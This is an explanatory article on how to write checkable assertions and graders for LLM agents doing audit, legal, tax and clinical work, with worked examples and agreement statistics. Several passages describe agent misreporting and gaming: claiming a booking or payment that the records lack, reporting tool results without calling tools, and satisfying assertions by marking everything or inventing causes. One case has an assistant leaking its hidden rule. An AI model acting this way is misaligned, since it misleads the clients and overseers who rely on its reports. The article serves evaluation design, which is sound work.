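# Writing Checkable Assertions for Open-Ended Professional Outputs of LLM Agents

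## What a checkable assertion is and how its graders are measured

A checkable assertion is a statement about a piece of work that named evidence can show to be true or false. For example, "The balance sheet balances in every forecast year" is checkable, but "The analysis is insightful" is not, at least until someone specifies what evidence would settle it. Developers write such assertions to test LLM agents, which are programs that use a large language model (LLM) to work through a task in many steps, reading files, running code and calling other tools. Agents now draft legal memos, valuation models, clinical advice and audit working papers. This work must satisfy a specification, meaning the professional rules, instructions and client requirements that govern it. Many different texts can satisfy the same specification, so a test cannot simply compare the output with one right answer.

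### What an agent leaves behind

An agent's run leaves evidence in several places. The deliverable is the work the agent hands over, such as a memo or a spreadsheet. The trajectory is the record of the agent's messages, its tool calls and what the tools returned. The run may also have changed files or records elsewhere, for example by sending an email or entering a booking. Anthropic's developer guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes an agent that ends its run with the message "Your flight has been booked". That message is part of the trajectory, but the traveller has a seat only if the reservation is in the database.

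Professional tasks produce a lot of evidence for a grader to check. Dücker, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments*, studied agents on tasks from BankerToolBench, a benchmark of junior investment bankers' work, such as merger models and discounted-cash-flow analyses. The average task takes a banker five hours. The agents made about 25 tool calls per run and delivered office files, often several at once, so even checking whether a chart in the slides agrees with the financial model behind it can mean opening two or three files.

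### Why comparison with a model answer fails

Comparing an output with a commissioned reference answer is the obvious test, but it can go wrong even when the answer is a number. Anthropic describes a grader for CORE-Bench, another agent benchmark, that marked "96.12" wrong because the reference answer was "96.124991…". Opus 4.5's score rose from 42% to 95% after researchers fixed this and several other faults and gave the agent a less restrictive set-up.

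Prose is harder to grade because competent people disagree about it even when they have the model answer. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a survey of how people and machines grade legal writing, reports a German study in which 15 or 16 correctors marked each of 15 practice exams. They all had the model solution but no point scheme. The highest and lowest grades for the same exam differed by an average of 6.47 points on an 18-point scale. German examination law forbids examiners from marking a defensible, consistently argued solution as wrong merely because it departs from the expected one.

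Analysts' figures can also differ too much for one analyst's work to serve as the answer key. *One Analyst Is Not Ground Truth* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) used 137 valuation workbooks in which practising analysts had independently modelled the same 65 companies. It treated one analyst's workbook as the key and scored another's against it. The score was the share of up to nine quantities that fell within a set tolerance of the key, such as 5% for forecast revenue and 10% for the implied share price. The median score across 108 comparisons was 0.33. It was the same when only models from the same fiscal year were compared, so stale data does not explain the disagreement. Even with tolerances four times as wide, which would accept a share price 40% off the key, a third of the comparisons scored below 0.70.

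The disagreement varied by input. Analysts matched on the risk-free interest rate, which anyone can look up, in 66% of comparisons. They matched on the weighted average cost of capital (WACC), the rate at which an analyst discounts a company's future cash flows, in only 13%. An answer key therefore works for only some parts of a deliverable, which is a reason to break the deliverable up before grading it.

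Graders also need to detect what an output leaves out. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, had specialists rate 4,249 actions that a physician might take across 100 real consultation cases, and then compared the advice of 24 AI systems with those ratings. In more than 80% of the severe errors, the advice left out something the patient needed. A score for similarity to a reference answer does not distinguish a missing blood test from a missing courtesy. A grader that checks only for false statements would give a blank response full marks, although doing nothing carried a potential for severe harm in 37% of Wu and colleagues' cases. Test designers do make this mistake. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites a review of agent benchmarks in which agents that did nothing passed 38% of the airline-booking tasks.

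The remedy is to list in advance what the work must contain, including acceptable alternatives, as Wu and colleagues did. Work that passes can still contain errors or omissions that the list doesn't cover, as *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), a benchmark of audit working papers, explicitly warns. Coverage is a separate measure of how much of the specification the list includes.

### The four parts of an assertion

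A complete assertion has a condition under which it applies, an expected behaviour, the evidence to inspect, and a verdict. An item from Lu and colleagues' valuation tests and one from Anthropic's guide, recast with simple verdicts, divide up like this:

| Part | Valuation workbook | Customer refund |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | The company is not a bank | The customer is due a refund |
| Expected behaviour | The WACC lies within the range that professional practice supports | The refund has gone through |
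| Evidence | The WACC in the workbook, and a range drawn from analysts' own workbooks | The refund record after the run, whatever the agent's last message claims |
| Verdict | Met, unmet or not applicable | Met, unmet or not applicable |

Authors tend to leave the condition out because it seems obvious. Analysts do not value banks by discounting cash flows at a WACC, so a good bank model fails a WACC assertion that lacks the condition. Lu and colleagues drop items that do not apply from the average instead of scoring them zero. They also drop items whose values they cannot measure, though that choice is less clearly right. *DuMateBench* (2026), a benchmark of office workflows, instead gives an unassessed item no credit, so that incomplete evidence cannot raise a score. A zero is unfair when the requirement does not apply, but marking an item "not applicable" when the agent left the figure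 out risks rewarding the omission. It seems safer to label the two cases separately.

Evidence is the part most often missing. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) collected requirements from several existing benchmarks and removed about 6% of them as ambiguous or unverifiable. Their example is a requirement for the "most up-to-date" information that gives no source, date or snapshot. Two careful graders could check it on different days, reach different verdicts and both be right. They also removed items that bundled several independent conditions, because a report that meets only some of them has no correct verdict.

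Peng and colleagues chose a yes-or-no verdict, reasoning that people can reproduce it, while a graded scale needs further design and more subjective calibration. *DuMateBench* instead uses levels from 0 to 4, and Lu and colleagues distinguish a pass from excellent work on the items that call for judgement. Anthropic offers a test of a task that is useful with any scale, which is that two experts in the field, working separately, should reach the same verdict.

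### The criterion and the grader

To test an output, a developer must decide what to check and who or what gives the verdict (the grader). The check can be a criterion written in ordinary language or a rule written in code. A rubric collects the criteria for a task, usually with weights. Promptfoo's *Model-graded metrics*, documentation for a tool that tests LLM applications, shows that these decisions are separate, since a developer can send the same written criterion to a language model that reads only the output or to an agent that can also inspect the workspace. The grader can even change unintentionally, because under one Promptfoo setting the model under test grades its own answers unless the developer names another grader.

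When a result looks wrong, the fault may lie in the criterion or in how the grader applied it. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, found that some of its own tasks told agents to reach a stated score, but the grading required them to exceed it. Agents that followed the instruction failed, and a better grader would not have helped because the rule itself was wrong. Peng and colleagues describe a case where the criterion was sound but the grader misapplied it. The criterion required a coding assistant not to quote or paraphrase its hidden instructions. The assistant rightly refused to paste a secret key but revealed the hidden rule when explaining why, and the language model that graded it passed it anyway.

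Four kinds of grader are in use. One is the deterministic check, which is code that always returns the same verdict on the same input. Promptfoo's *Deterministic metrics* include tests for an exact match, a given phrase and valid JSON (a structured data format). Such checks are fast and cheap, but *DuMateBench* points out that they cannot establish on their own whether a report suits its readers.

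An LLM judge is a language model that decides whether an output meets a given criterion. It can grade free prose, but its verdicts can vary from run to run, and Anthropic advises developers to calibrate it against human experts.

A verifier agent is an LLM judge with tools, so it can open a spreadsheet, trace a formula and recompute a figure before it gives a verdict. Dücker and colleagues built a verifier agent called Gandalf, which works on a copy of the graded agent's files so that it cannot alter the originals.

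In an expert panel, qualified people judge the work independently, and a reviewer settles their differences to produce an adjudicated label. Panels are slow and expensive, and developers use them mainly to find out how far to trust the other graders.

Most serious test suites combine several types of grader. In Lu and colleagues' benchmark of 56 items, code grades 29, an LLM judge grades 23, and numerical rules such as the WACC range grade the remaining 4.

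### From unit tests to rubrics

The word "assertion" comes from program checking. Leroy (2021), in *How can we reason about software?*, reproduces a 1949 talk in which Alan Turing compared checking a program to checking a long addition. Given only five four-digit numbers and their total, 26104, the checker has to go through the whole sum at one sitting because of the carries. If the sheet also shows the total of each column, the work splits into small separate assertions, such as 3 + 9 + 7 + 3 + 7 = 29, plus one short addition at the end. Turing proposed that programmers supply such assertions about the states of the machine, so that a checker could verify them independently and in any order. Splitting up the checking has much the same appeal for a fifty-page deliverable, although a list of criteria does not prove a memo correct in the way that Turing's assertions together proved a routine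 correct.

Early agent benchmarks used only tasks that code could grade. Dücker and colleagues cite SWE-bench, which runs unit tests (short programs that check whether software produces the expected results) on an agent's repairs, and WebArena, which uses programmed checks on web browser tasks. Peng and colleagues report that tests of written output also began with instructions that code could verify, such as a required format or keyword. As outputs grew longer, researchers moved on to checking individual facts and then to criteria in ordinary language. Nagl finds that since 2025, legal benchmarks and teaching tools have converged on a rubric that an expert writes for each task and an LLM applies. The 24 banking tasks that Dücker and colleagues examined each had 67 to 128 expert-written criteria.

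### Measuring a grader

A grader that is not a fixed rule makes mistakes, and the usual way to count them is to compare its verdicts with adjudicated labels on the same criteria. Four outcomes are possible:

| | Experts: met | Experts: unmet |
|---|---|---|
| **Grader: met** | *a* | *b* (false passes) |
| **Grader: unmet** | *c* (false fails) | *d* |

With *N* criteria in all, raw agreement is the share on which grader and experts coincide:

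$$p_o = \frac{a+d}{N}$$

Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement that chance would produce, given how often each side says "met" and "unmet":

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}, \qquad p_e = \frac{(a+b)(a+c) + (c+d)(b+d)}{N^2}$$

Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance-level agreement gives 0. Balanced accuracy takes the grader's success rate on met criteria and its success rate on unmet criteria, and averages the two:

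$$\text{BAcc} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{a}{a+c} + \frac{d}{b+d}\right)$$

F1 on unmet criteria concentrates on the failures. It combines precision, the share of the grader's "unmet" verdicts that are right, *d*/(*c*+*d*), with recall, the share of truly unmet criteria that the grader finds, *d*/(*b*+*d*). Their harmonic mean simplifies to

$$F_1 = \frac{2d}{2d + b + c}$$

Suppose experts find 80 of 100 criteria met, and a lazy grader says "met" every time. Then *a* = 80, *b* = 20, and *c* and *d* are both 0. Raw agreement is 80%, which sounds respectable. Chance agreement is (100 × 80 + 0 × 20)/10,000, also 80%, so kappa is 0. Balanced accuracy is the average of 100% and 0%, or 50%, and F1 is 0 because the grader has not found a single failure. Two other graders on the same 100 criteria make useful company for it:

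| Grader | Raw agreement | Kappa | Balanced accuracy | F1 on unmet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always says "met" | 80% | 0 | 50% | 0 |
| Always says "unmet" | 20% | 0 | 50% | 0.33 |
| Finds 15 of the 20 failures, wrongly fails 5 of the 80 good items | 90% | 0.69 | 84% | 0.75 |

The last grader can tell met criteria from unmet ones, yet its raw agreement is only ten points higher than that of the grader that cannot. F1 gives 0.33 to a grader that rejects everything and would give it 0.67 if half the criteria were unmet, so F1 scores from datasets with different shares of failures are not comparable. Balanced accuracy does not shift with that share, but it weighs the two error rates equally, which may not suit a hospital or an audit firm for which a false pass is far worse than a false fail.

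A lazy grader that always answers "met" would be 66.3% accurate on Dücker and colleagues' collection of 2,464 banking criteria, because 66.3% of them are met. They therefore report F1 on unmet criteria. The two bankers who labelled the collection agreed on 92.1% of the verdicts, with a kappa of 0.82. Kappa is lower mostly because it corrects for chance agreement, and two people guessing "met" about two thirds of the time would agree on some 55% of criteria. Peng and colleagues, who rank their judges by balanced accuracy, report 90.4% raw agreement between their two sets of human labels and a kappa of 0.808.

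Caban notes that kappa fits only when the same two graders label every item; rotating panels and missing labels require related statistics, such as Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha. Caban also surveyed 55 papers on agent evaluation and found that 26 reported no chance-corrected agreement figure. A high kappa shows only that two graders apply a standard in the same way. They can agree perfectly and both be wrong about the work if the criterion leaves out what the client needed or if both see the same misleading evidence.

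## Turning a professional requirement into assertions

Professionals write their rules for colleagues who can fill in the gaps. An audit manual tells staff to investigate exceptions "properly", a law firm wants "current" authority, and an experienced reader knows roughly what each word demands. A grader needs to know exactly. Developers therefore have to go through the specification and settle what each sentence requires, in which cases and on what evidence. The procedure has seven steps:

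1. Collect the obligations from professional rules, guidelines, the client's instructions and the agent's own instruction files.
2. Discard text that asks for nothing.
3. Split any sentence that makes several demands.
4. Rewrite each demand as "When (condition), the agent shall (observable behaviour)".
5. Name the evidence that will settle it.
6. Fix the dates, sources and tolerances.
7. Sort the results by the grader each one needs.

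### Collecting the obligations

Statutes and professional standards are the obvious place to start. *TaxBench*, a benchmark in preparation at Columbia DAPLab, aims to extract more than 500 rules from tax law and official guidance. It also records which rule prevails when two overlap. A client's wishes can override a firm's house style but not a tax statute, so the obligations need to be ranked before anyone writes assertions from them.

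The agent's instruction files usually add more requirements. Many agents load a "skill", a folder of instructions and supporting files for one kind of task. OpenAI's *Agent Skills* documentation describes skills for its Codex agent that follow an open standard. Most skill authors are subject experts rather than engineers, according to Anthropic's *Improving skill-creator*, and some skills record how one team likes to work, such as its criteria for reviewing non-disclosure agreements. Such a skill is useful only as far as it matches the team's real procedure, so someone from the team should confirm the list.

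Some instructions are nearly assertions. OpenAI keeps short if/then rules in the instruction files of two of its code repositories. One rule requires the agent to run a verification skill if a change affects tests or build behaviour. More often, the author has to look for what the instruction file leaves out. In its *Build skills* guide, OpenAI asks authors to specify the input the workflow expects, the steps to follow and what the user should receive. It also asks them to specify which facts the model must not infer and when it should ask a question, stop or decline. The prohibition on inferring facts is important in professional work because a guess can look just like a finding. TaxBench's scenarios separate the information the agent receives at the start from the information it has to request.

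Tan, Huang and Sun (2026), in *Skill Coverage*, explain step by step how to turn such a document into a list. They first wrote out the obligations in a few skills by hand. They then gave a language model those examples and the full text of each new skill, and used it to propose candidates, aiming to miss as few obligations as possible. Each candidate came with its source passage, a condition and an expected behaviour. Human auditors then decided which candidates to keep, discard, merge, split or repair.

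The auditors dropped author names, version numbers and background, such as why somebody created the skill. They kept obligations, prohibitions, required tools, workflow steps, properties of the deliverable and warnings about common mistakes. A quick test is whether an agent could violate the sentence. No agent can violate "Control testing is central to a risk-based audit", so it yields no assertion. The auditors kept a link from each remaining item to its source passage, so a reviewer can compare the assertion's wording with the rule, and a developer can find the assertions that need changing when the rule changes.

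### The sentence form and its origin

The "When …, the agent shall …" pattern comes from engineering. In 2009, Mavin, Wilkinson and colleagues, in *EARS (Easy Approach to Requirements Syntax)*, described how a group at Rolls-Royce extracted requirements for jet-engine controllers from a European airworthiness code. Years of amendments had left the code with long paragraphs that mixed requirements with design guidance and background. The group listed eight common faults in requirements written in ordinary prose: ambiguity, vagueness, complexity, omission, duplication, wordiness, untestability, and instructions on how to build a system where the reader needs to know what it should do. They then rewrote every requirement to one pattern:

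> (preconditions) (trigger) the (system) shall (response)

The system owes the response only if the preconditions hold and the trigger occurs, though some requirements have neither. Keywords mark five variants:

| Variant | Engine controller | Invented counterpart for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Always active (no keyword) | The control system shall prevent engine overspeed | The agent shall keep client names out of web searches |
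| **When** an event occurs | When the aircraft commands continuous ignition, the system shall switch it on | When the client sends a new draft contract, the agent shall update the list of clauses |
| **While** a state lasts | While the aircraft is in flight, the system shall keep fuel flow above a set minimum | While a figure awaits the client's confirmation, the agent shall label it provisional |
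| **Where** a feature exists | Where the system includes overspeed protection, it shall test that protection before dispatch | Where the group has a foreign subsidiary, the agent shall cover withholding tax |
| **If** something goes wrong, **then** | If the airspeed fault flag is set, then the system shall use modelled airspeed | If two source documents disagree, then the agent shall report both figures |

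The 36 original requirements became 47 because some clauses had combined several demands, and their average length fell from 36.9 words to 25.6. By the group's own count, complexity, duplication and untestability disappeared, while ambiguity, vagueness and wordiness decreased. The count of omissions also fell to zero, but Mavin and colleagues warn against trusting that figure because they had no evidence that they had found every missing requirement. The trial was small, and the group kept adjusting the templates until the text fitted them, so the results may overstate how well the method works. Even so, the method has spread well beyond one company, and *Easy Approach to Requirements Syntax*, a reference article, lists Airbus, Bosch and Dyson among its users.

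The form does not make a vague word precise. One rewritten requirement forbids the controller from causing "unacceptable" thrust oscillations, and someone still has to decide how much oscillation is acceptable. A template in Glinz's (2020) course notes, *Requirements Engineering I*, helps because it has a separate slot for a restriction. In the example, the system must send an unlock command to a turnstile within 100 milliseconds of sensing a valid card. An assertion about a valuation can use that slot for a rounding tolerance, and one about a tax return can use it for a filing date.

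Tan and colleagues use "When" for every variant. If an obligation holds throughout a task, the task itself is the condition. One of their examples is an instruction to use Excel formulas and not paste in values calculated elsewhere. They rewrite it to require that, when the agent adds calculated values to a spreadsheet, Excel formulas produce them. The assertion does not apply if the agent adds no calculated values. The agent fails if it calculates the values in Python and writes in the results, even if every number is right and it tells the user in its last message that the workbook uses formulas.

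### Repairing statements that nobody can check

Peng and colleagues screened their criteria for four faults: relying on subjective preference, depending on missing external information, combining several independent conditions in one item, and lacking the evidence needed to label the item. Writers can repair most such criteria if they catch the faults early.

The most familiar fault is the use of preference words such as "clearly". *ProfBench* (2025), a benchmark of professional tasks, includes a criterion that requires a report to state that a breach of a vaccine-finance body's liquidity policy could harm its credit rating profile. Another criterion is "Present findings clearly to allow for effective use." A grader can look for the first statement in the text, but the second depends on the grader's taste. To repair it, the author can ask an expert what a reader would be unable to do with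 an unclear report. If the answer is "find out what we recommend and what it costs", the assertion becomes "The first page shall contain the recommendation and its total cost".

The repaired version covers less than the original, since a report can put its recommendation on the first page and still be unclear. OpenAI's *How evals drive the next chapter in AI for businesses* (2025) warns that rubrics can overemphasize superficial items. Agent Skills' *Evaluating skills*, the guide accompanying the open standard, recommends leaving qualities such as writing style to human reviewers. That seems right for whatever part of "clear" the repaired version doesn't cover.

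Authors can also overcorrect and make an assertion too strict. Agent Skills gives the example of requiring the exact phrase "Total Revenue: $X", which would fail a correct report with different wording. An assertion that requires only "a summary" is too loose, because an agent can technically satisfy it with one empty sentence under the heading "Summary". The guide tells graders to fail such an output, but it is safer for the author to specify what the summary must contain.

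If an assertion depends on outside information, that information should be attached. A grader can't decide whether an expense report "complies with the client's travel policy" without the policy, and the agent needs the same version. Anthropic describes a related fault in Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of technical tasks. One task asked for a script without naming a file path, but the tests looked for it at a particular path, so an agent could do everything right and still fail. Anthropic's rule is that everything the grader checks should be clear from the task description, so sometimes the task needs fixing rather than the assertion.

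The phrase "most up-to-date" needs a source and a date. "The model uses the most up-to-date risk-free rate" might become "The model uses the ten-year government bond yield that the central bank published for 30 September 2026, to within 0.05 percentage points". If the agent works with live data, the test software can save a copy of the source during the run and grade against that copy.

Compound statements need to be split into separate assertions. "The memo identifies the late filing, calculates the penalty and recommends disclosure" contains three requirements, and a memo may well meet only two of them. But a discount rate between 7% and 9% is a single requirement, even though code would check it with two comparisons. When deciding whether to split a statement, it helps to ask whether good work could meet one part without the other, and whether the developer would want to know which part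 failed.

Some statements concern things that leave no evidence, such as whether an agent "considered the alternatives carefully". A grader can instead check whether the memo names at least two alternatives and gives a reason for rejecting each. Anthropic suggests letting a language model grader answer "Unknown" when it lacks the information for a verdict, since it may otherwise invent one. Repeated "Unknown" verdicts on one item would be a good reason to re-examine the evidence the author named for it.

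### An audit memo, worked through

This example is invented. Marlow Tools requires its finance manager to approve every supplier payment above €10,000 before the bank releases it. An audit firm has drawn a sample of 25 such payments from 2025, and it asks an agent to compare them with the approval log and write a memo on whether the control worked. The firm's manual contains this passage:

> Control testing is central to a risk-based audit. State the population. Test each sampled payment for prior approval and report exceptions. Investigate exceptions properly and document the cause. Do not conclude that a control is effective while exceptions remain unexplained. Show professional scepticism throughout.

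The developer prepared the file and so knows what the agent should find. The company made 412 payments above the threshold in 2025. In the sample, payments 8 and 17 left the bank before the log shows an approval. For payment 8, the file contains a notice of a system outage and a paper form that the manager signed before the release, but nothing in the file explains payment 17.

The developer drops the first sentence of the passage because it contains no requirement. "State the population" could mean the number of payments or their total value, and the developer chooses the number. The developer also specifies the year, the ledger export to count from, and that a payment of exactly €10,000 does not count. The agent could not guess these choices, so the developer adds the field "Number of payments above €10,000, calendar year 2025" to the memo template.

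The sentence about testing each payment makes two demands, one for a complete set of results and one for correct results. "Properly" is a preference word. An audit manager explains that proper investigation means pointing to the explanation if the file contains one and admitting that there is none if it does not. Asked about "professional scepticism", the manager replies that a sceptical auditor would want to know whether other payments had slipped through. The passage turns into eight assertions:

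| | Assertion | Evidence | Grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The memo shall give the number of payments above €10,000 in 2025 (412, no tolerance) | The population field; the ledger export of 15 January 2026 | Code |
| 2 | The results table shall have one row for each of the 25 sampled payments | The results table; the sample list | Code |
| 3 | When the log shows no approval before the bank released a payment, the results table shall mark that payment as an exception | The results table; approval and release times, all in local time | Code |
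| 4 | When the log shows an approval before the release, the results table shall mark the payment as passed | The same | Code |
| 5 | When a document in the file explains an exception, the memo shall cite that document as the explanation | The memo's references and the files they lead to | Verifier agent |
| 6 | When nothing in the file explains an exception, the memo shall describe its cause as unresolved | The memo's passage on payment 17; the developer's note that no explanation exists | LLM judge |
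| 7 | When an exception remains unexplained, the memo shall not conclude that the control was effective | The memo's conclusion | LLM judge |
| 8 | When an exception remains unexplained, the memo shall propose a step that could show whether other payments left the bank without prior approval | The memo's proposed next steps | Two audit managers, with a third to settle differences |

Items 3 and 4 belong together. With item 3 alone, an agent could get full marks by marking all 25 payments as exceptions.

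The conditions of items 5 and 6 depend on facts of the case that the agent cannot change. If the assertion were "When the memo gives a cause for an exception, a document in the file shall support it", an agent could escape it by giving no cause, because the item would then count as not applicable. Under the current conditions, an agent fails item 6 if it invents a reason for payment 17, and fails item 5 if it calls payment 8 unresolved because it never opened the outage notice.

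An LLM grades item 7 by reading the whole conclusion. Code could grade it if the template had a box for the conclusion, but the agent might tick "further work needed" and then write a paragraph assuring the reader that the control works. People grade item 8 because several proposals would be acceptable, such as a larger sample or a comparison of all 412 payments with the log. Once the managers have judged enough proposals, the developer may be able to describe the acceptable ones well enough for an LLM to grade the item.

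### A legal memo and a clinical note

Two shorter examples, also invented, raise problems that the audit memo does not. A law firm asks an agent whether a cap on liability in a client's contract is enforceable, and its style guide requires "the most up-to-date case law". The repair takes two assertions:

- The memo shall cite at least one appellate decision from the governing jurisdiction on the enforceability of liability caps.
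- When the memo relies on a decision, no later decision in the case-law database, as it stood on 1 October 2026, shall have overruled it on that point.

The second assertion's condition depends on what the agent wrote. The first draft in the audit example had the same weakness, but it does less harm here because an agent that cites nothing fails the first assertion. Neither assertion names a particular case, so a lawyer's unexpected but sound choice of authority can pass. A verifier agent with a saved copy of the database could check both assertions.

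In the clinical example, an agent writes the note of a consultation from a transcript, and the clinic wants "appropriate safety-netting", meaning advice on which symptoms should bring the patient back. It is tempting to take a list of warning symptoms from a guideline and require all of them in the note. That would reward the agent for recording advice the doctor never gave. The note is a record, so its evidence is the transcript:

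- When the doctor named warning symptoms in the consultation, the note shall list each of them.
- When the doctor named none, the note shall not record any such advice.

An LLM judge can decide both from the transcript. Whether the doctor should have given the advice is a fair question about the doctor's work, not the agent's. If the clinic wants the agent to point out the gap, the clinic should ask for a separate alert and write an assertion for it.

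### Requirements that nobody states

All these examples begin with a written instruction, but some of the most important requirements appear nowhere in the client's request. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a family of benchmarks of professional work, includes a tax case with such a requirement. Anna moved out of her condo in August 2024 and asked whether selling it in October 2026 or January 2027 would be better for her taxes. US homeowners can exclude up to $250,000 of gain from tax, usually only if they lived in the home for at least two of the five years before the sale. An agent correctly concluded that both dates would satisfy the residence requirement.

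It did not mention that Anna would stop meeting the residence requirement around the end of August 2027. For a sale on that date, the five-year period begins at the end of August 2022 and includes only the last two years before her move. Each further month of delay removes a month of residence from that period. If she sold later, Anna could lose the exclusion without having heard of the deadline. OpenAI's Astra did not identify the deadline in any of its five attempts, while Anthropic's Opus identified it in all five.

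The advice answered Anna's question, and every statement in it could be true, so it would pass a list of assertions taken only from her request. The missing assertion might read, "When a client is choosing a sale date and a later sale would forfeit a tax relief, the advice shall give the last date on which the client qualifies." In Anna's case, the expected answer is the end of August 2027, in any wording.

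A grader can fairly check for something the task never mentions if an expert could infer it from the materials. An adviser can work out Anna's deadline from her moving date and the tax rule, so checking for it is consistent with Anthropic's rule that everything the grader checks should be clear from the task. The file path in Terminal-Bench doesn't qualify, because the test's author chose it arbitrarily and even an expert couldn't infer it. A developer can check whether a requirement qualifies by giving an expert only the materials the agent receives and asking what good advice must include. Surge AI has tax experts write the tasks and criteria, and each task goes through three layers of expert review for correctness, completeness and solvability.

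In a similar case from the benchmark, the owner of an industrial silo-services company assumes that it operates only in Alabama, but a dispatch log shows crews at work in five states, so it may have tax obligations in each. The best model passed only 10.8% of its attempts across the 50 tax environments, where a pass means meeting at least 95% of a task's criteria. Those criteria also cover calculations and supporting evidence, so the figure does not measure how often agents miss issues the client didn't ask about.

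Developers can find unstated requirements in several ways. OpenAI advises them to go through the workflow with experts and define what success looks like and what to avoid at each step. It also recommends reading 50 to 100 outputs from an early version and sorting the errors into types. *Building self-improving tax agents with Codex* describes a product that records practitioners' corrections along with the path from source document to submitted figure, so that a correction can become a new test. The "If …, then" template also helps. Mavin and colleagues created it for unwanted events because, in their experience, such events were a major source of omissions from early requirements. An author can take each input in turn and ask what the agent should do if that input is missing, late or inconsistent with another.

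If a suite is full of hidden problems, developers can also end up building an agent that warns about everything. Anthropic had a similar problem when it tested web search in Claude.ai, and it had to include questions the model should answer without searching as well as questions that needed a search. Anna's case would benefit from a companion case in which the client has already sold the home, so a warning about August 2027 would be useless. OpenAI tells skill authors to test requests that should not activate the skill, and incomplete requests that should lead to a follow-up question.

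### Revising the list

The published guidance differs on when to write assertions. Agent Skills suggests waiting for the first outputs, since authors often do not know what good work looks like until they have seen some. Anthropic recommends building evaluations before the agent can pass them. For professional work, it makes sense to start with assertions that come from rules, such as statutes, because the rules do not depend on what the agent produces. Developers can then add others after reading outputs. A developer who writes the whole list after seeing outputs may end up describing what the current agent already does well.

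Published guidance also differs somewhat on whether to check the agent's steps or only its results. According to *Skill Creator V2 and Codex CLI* (2026), OpenAI's framework for testing skills has goals for outcome, process, style and efficiency, and the process goals include following the intended steps. Anthropic warns that checking for a fixed sequence of tool calls makes tests brittle, because agents find valid routes that the test's author did not expect. The author can usually decide whether to check a step by seeing whether the specification requires it. The order in which an agent opens files probably doesn't need an assertion, but testing an audit sample does, because an auditor who declares a control effective without testing the sample has broken a rule even if the control was effective.

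Before relying on the list, the developer should run it on a reference solution, a piece of work known to be good. Anthropic recommends one for each task, to show that the task is solvable and that the graders work. For example, the reference memo for Marlow Tools might fail item 3 because the bank recorded its times in a different time zone from the approval log.

Agent Skills recommends looking for assertions that always pass, always fail even on good work, or cannot be verified from the output. It also recommends removing or replacing any that pass both with and without the skill, because they don't measure the skill's value. That advice suits a developer measuring an improvement, but an audit firm might well keep item 7 even after the agent has passed it a hundred times. Anthropic distinguishes tests of an agent's new abilities from regression tests, which should pass nearly every time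 and show when an update breaks something that used to work.

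## Checks by code, including decision branches

Code checks four of the eight assertions for the Marlow Tools memo. For each, a program can find the value in a known place, such as a template field or a log, and apply a rule that requires no judgment. Deterministic checks like these need so few resources that a developer can rerun them after every change to the agent. The hard parts are choosing what to compare and making sure the program reads it correctly.

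### What a program can decide

The simplest checks are on the files themselves. *OmegaUse-OfficeVal* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 100 office tasks that take a person 2.32 hours on average. Its code first checks that each delivered file has the right format, opens normally and remains editable. A file that fails any of these checks scores zero. Other checks deduct points for damage, such as turning editable content into a picture. Code can also check for required fields, but it should also check their contents, since an agent can fill a field with "to be confirmed".

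To check a figure, the program recomputes it and accepts the agent's answer if the difference is within a stated tolerance. The program should start from the client's source data, because recomputing from the inputs in the agent's own spreadsheet checks only the arithmetic and doesn't catch a wrong input.

Totals that must reconcile need some care with rounding. Suppose a table shows three costs of €33,400 in thousands. The rows read 33, 33 and 33, which add up to 99, but the correct total is 100. Rounding moves each of *n* rows by at most half a unit and the total by at most another half, so an honest table can be out by no more than

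$$\frac{n+1}{2} \text{ units}$$

Because of rounding, a program that requires the rows to add up exactly to the total will fail some good tables. But if it allows a difference of 1% of the total, it may miss a small row that the agent left out. Ideally, the program should read the unrounded values behind the table, if the file contains them.

When an agent acts, its trajectory shows which tools it called, with what arguments and in what order. *VAmoS Part Deux* (Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues, 2026) tested voice agents on a simulated utility company's billing line. The agent must verify the caller before opening an account and quote a payment plan before creating one. For the payment plan, code looks for a quote, then a turn by the caller, then the tool call that creates the plan. This shows that the caller spoke in between, but not that they agreed.

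Such rules usually have conditions. Microsoft's *Systematic debugging for AI agents* describes AgentRx, a tool that generates executable constraints from tool definitions and company policies. One example is "Do not delete data without user confirmation". AgentRx checks each constraint only when its condition applies.

Order matters much more in some kinds of work than in others. *POLICYGUIDE* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) analysed three customer-service policies and found that 54.0% of the requirements in the telecom policy concerned ordered workflows, compared with 4.7% for the airline and 3.6% for the retailer. A check should cover only the order that the policy requires, such as identification before an account change. This avoids the brittleness Anthropic warns of in tests that require one fixed sequence of calls.

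The state of the records after the run is often better evidence than what the agent said. In Meyer and colleagues' tests, the simulated caller considered its goal met in 2,072 calls, but 1,122 of those (54.2%) failed the checks. The caller could hear the agent say that a payment was on record but could not look at the account. Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, found that some agents reported tool results without calling any tool. The share of runs with this fault ranged from 0 to 42.5% depending on the model. A good check also detects unwanted changes, so Meyer and colleagues require the expected account changes and no others.

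Records can mislead if the simulated tools that write them are faulty. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) audited 34 data-changing tools in four benchmarks and confirmed seven defects. In the telecom benchmark, a tool topped up a suspended phone line, contrary to its advertised behaviour. The evaluator rewarded agents for the top-up but failed the same run after the auditors repaired the tool. Developers therefore need to test simulated tools before grading agents on the results.

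### Legal citations

A citation in a legal memo needs three separate assertions: that the source exists, that the quotation matches it, and that the source supports the proposition. Code can verify the first two if it has access to the texts.

To check that a cited case exists, a program looks up the citation in a saved copy of a case-law database. It should compare the case name, court and year as well as the reference number, because an agent can attach a real number to an invented case. If the database is incomplete, a failed search should go to a person, because the case may still be real.

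To check a quotation, the program removes harmless differences between the two texts, such as curly quotation marks and line breaks. It then splits the quotation wherever the memo marks an omission or insertion, and searches the source for the pieces in order. Caban used a similar search on three language models that classified 55 research papers and had to quote the sentence behind each answer. Caban's search found between 85% and 89% of the quotations, depending on the question, while 8–10% appeared nowhere in the paper. Caban notes that an untraceable quotation does not necessarily make the model's answer wrong. In a legal memo, though, an invented quotation is a serious error even if the legal conclusion is right.

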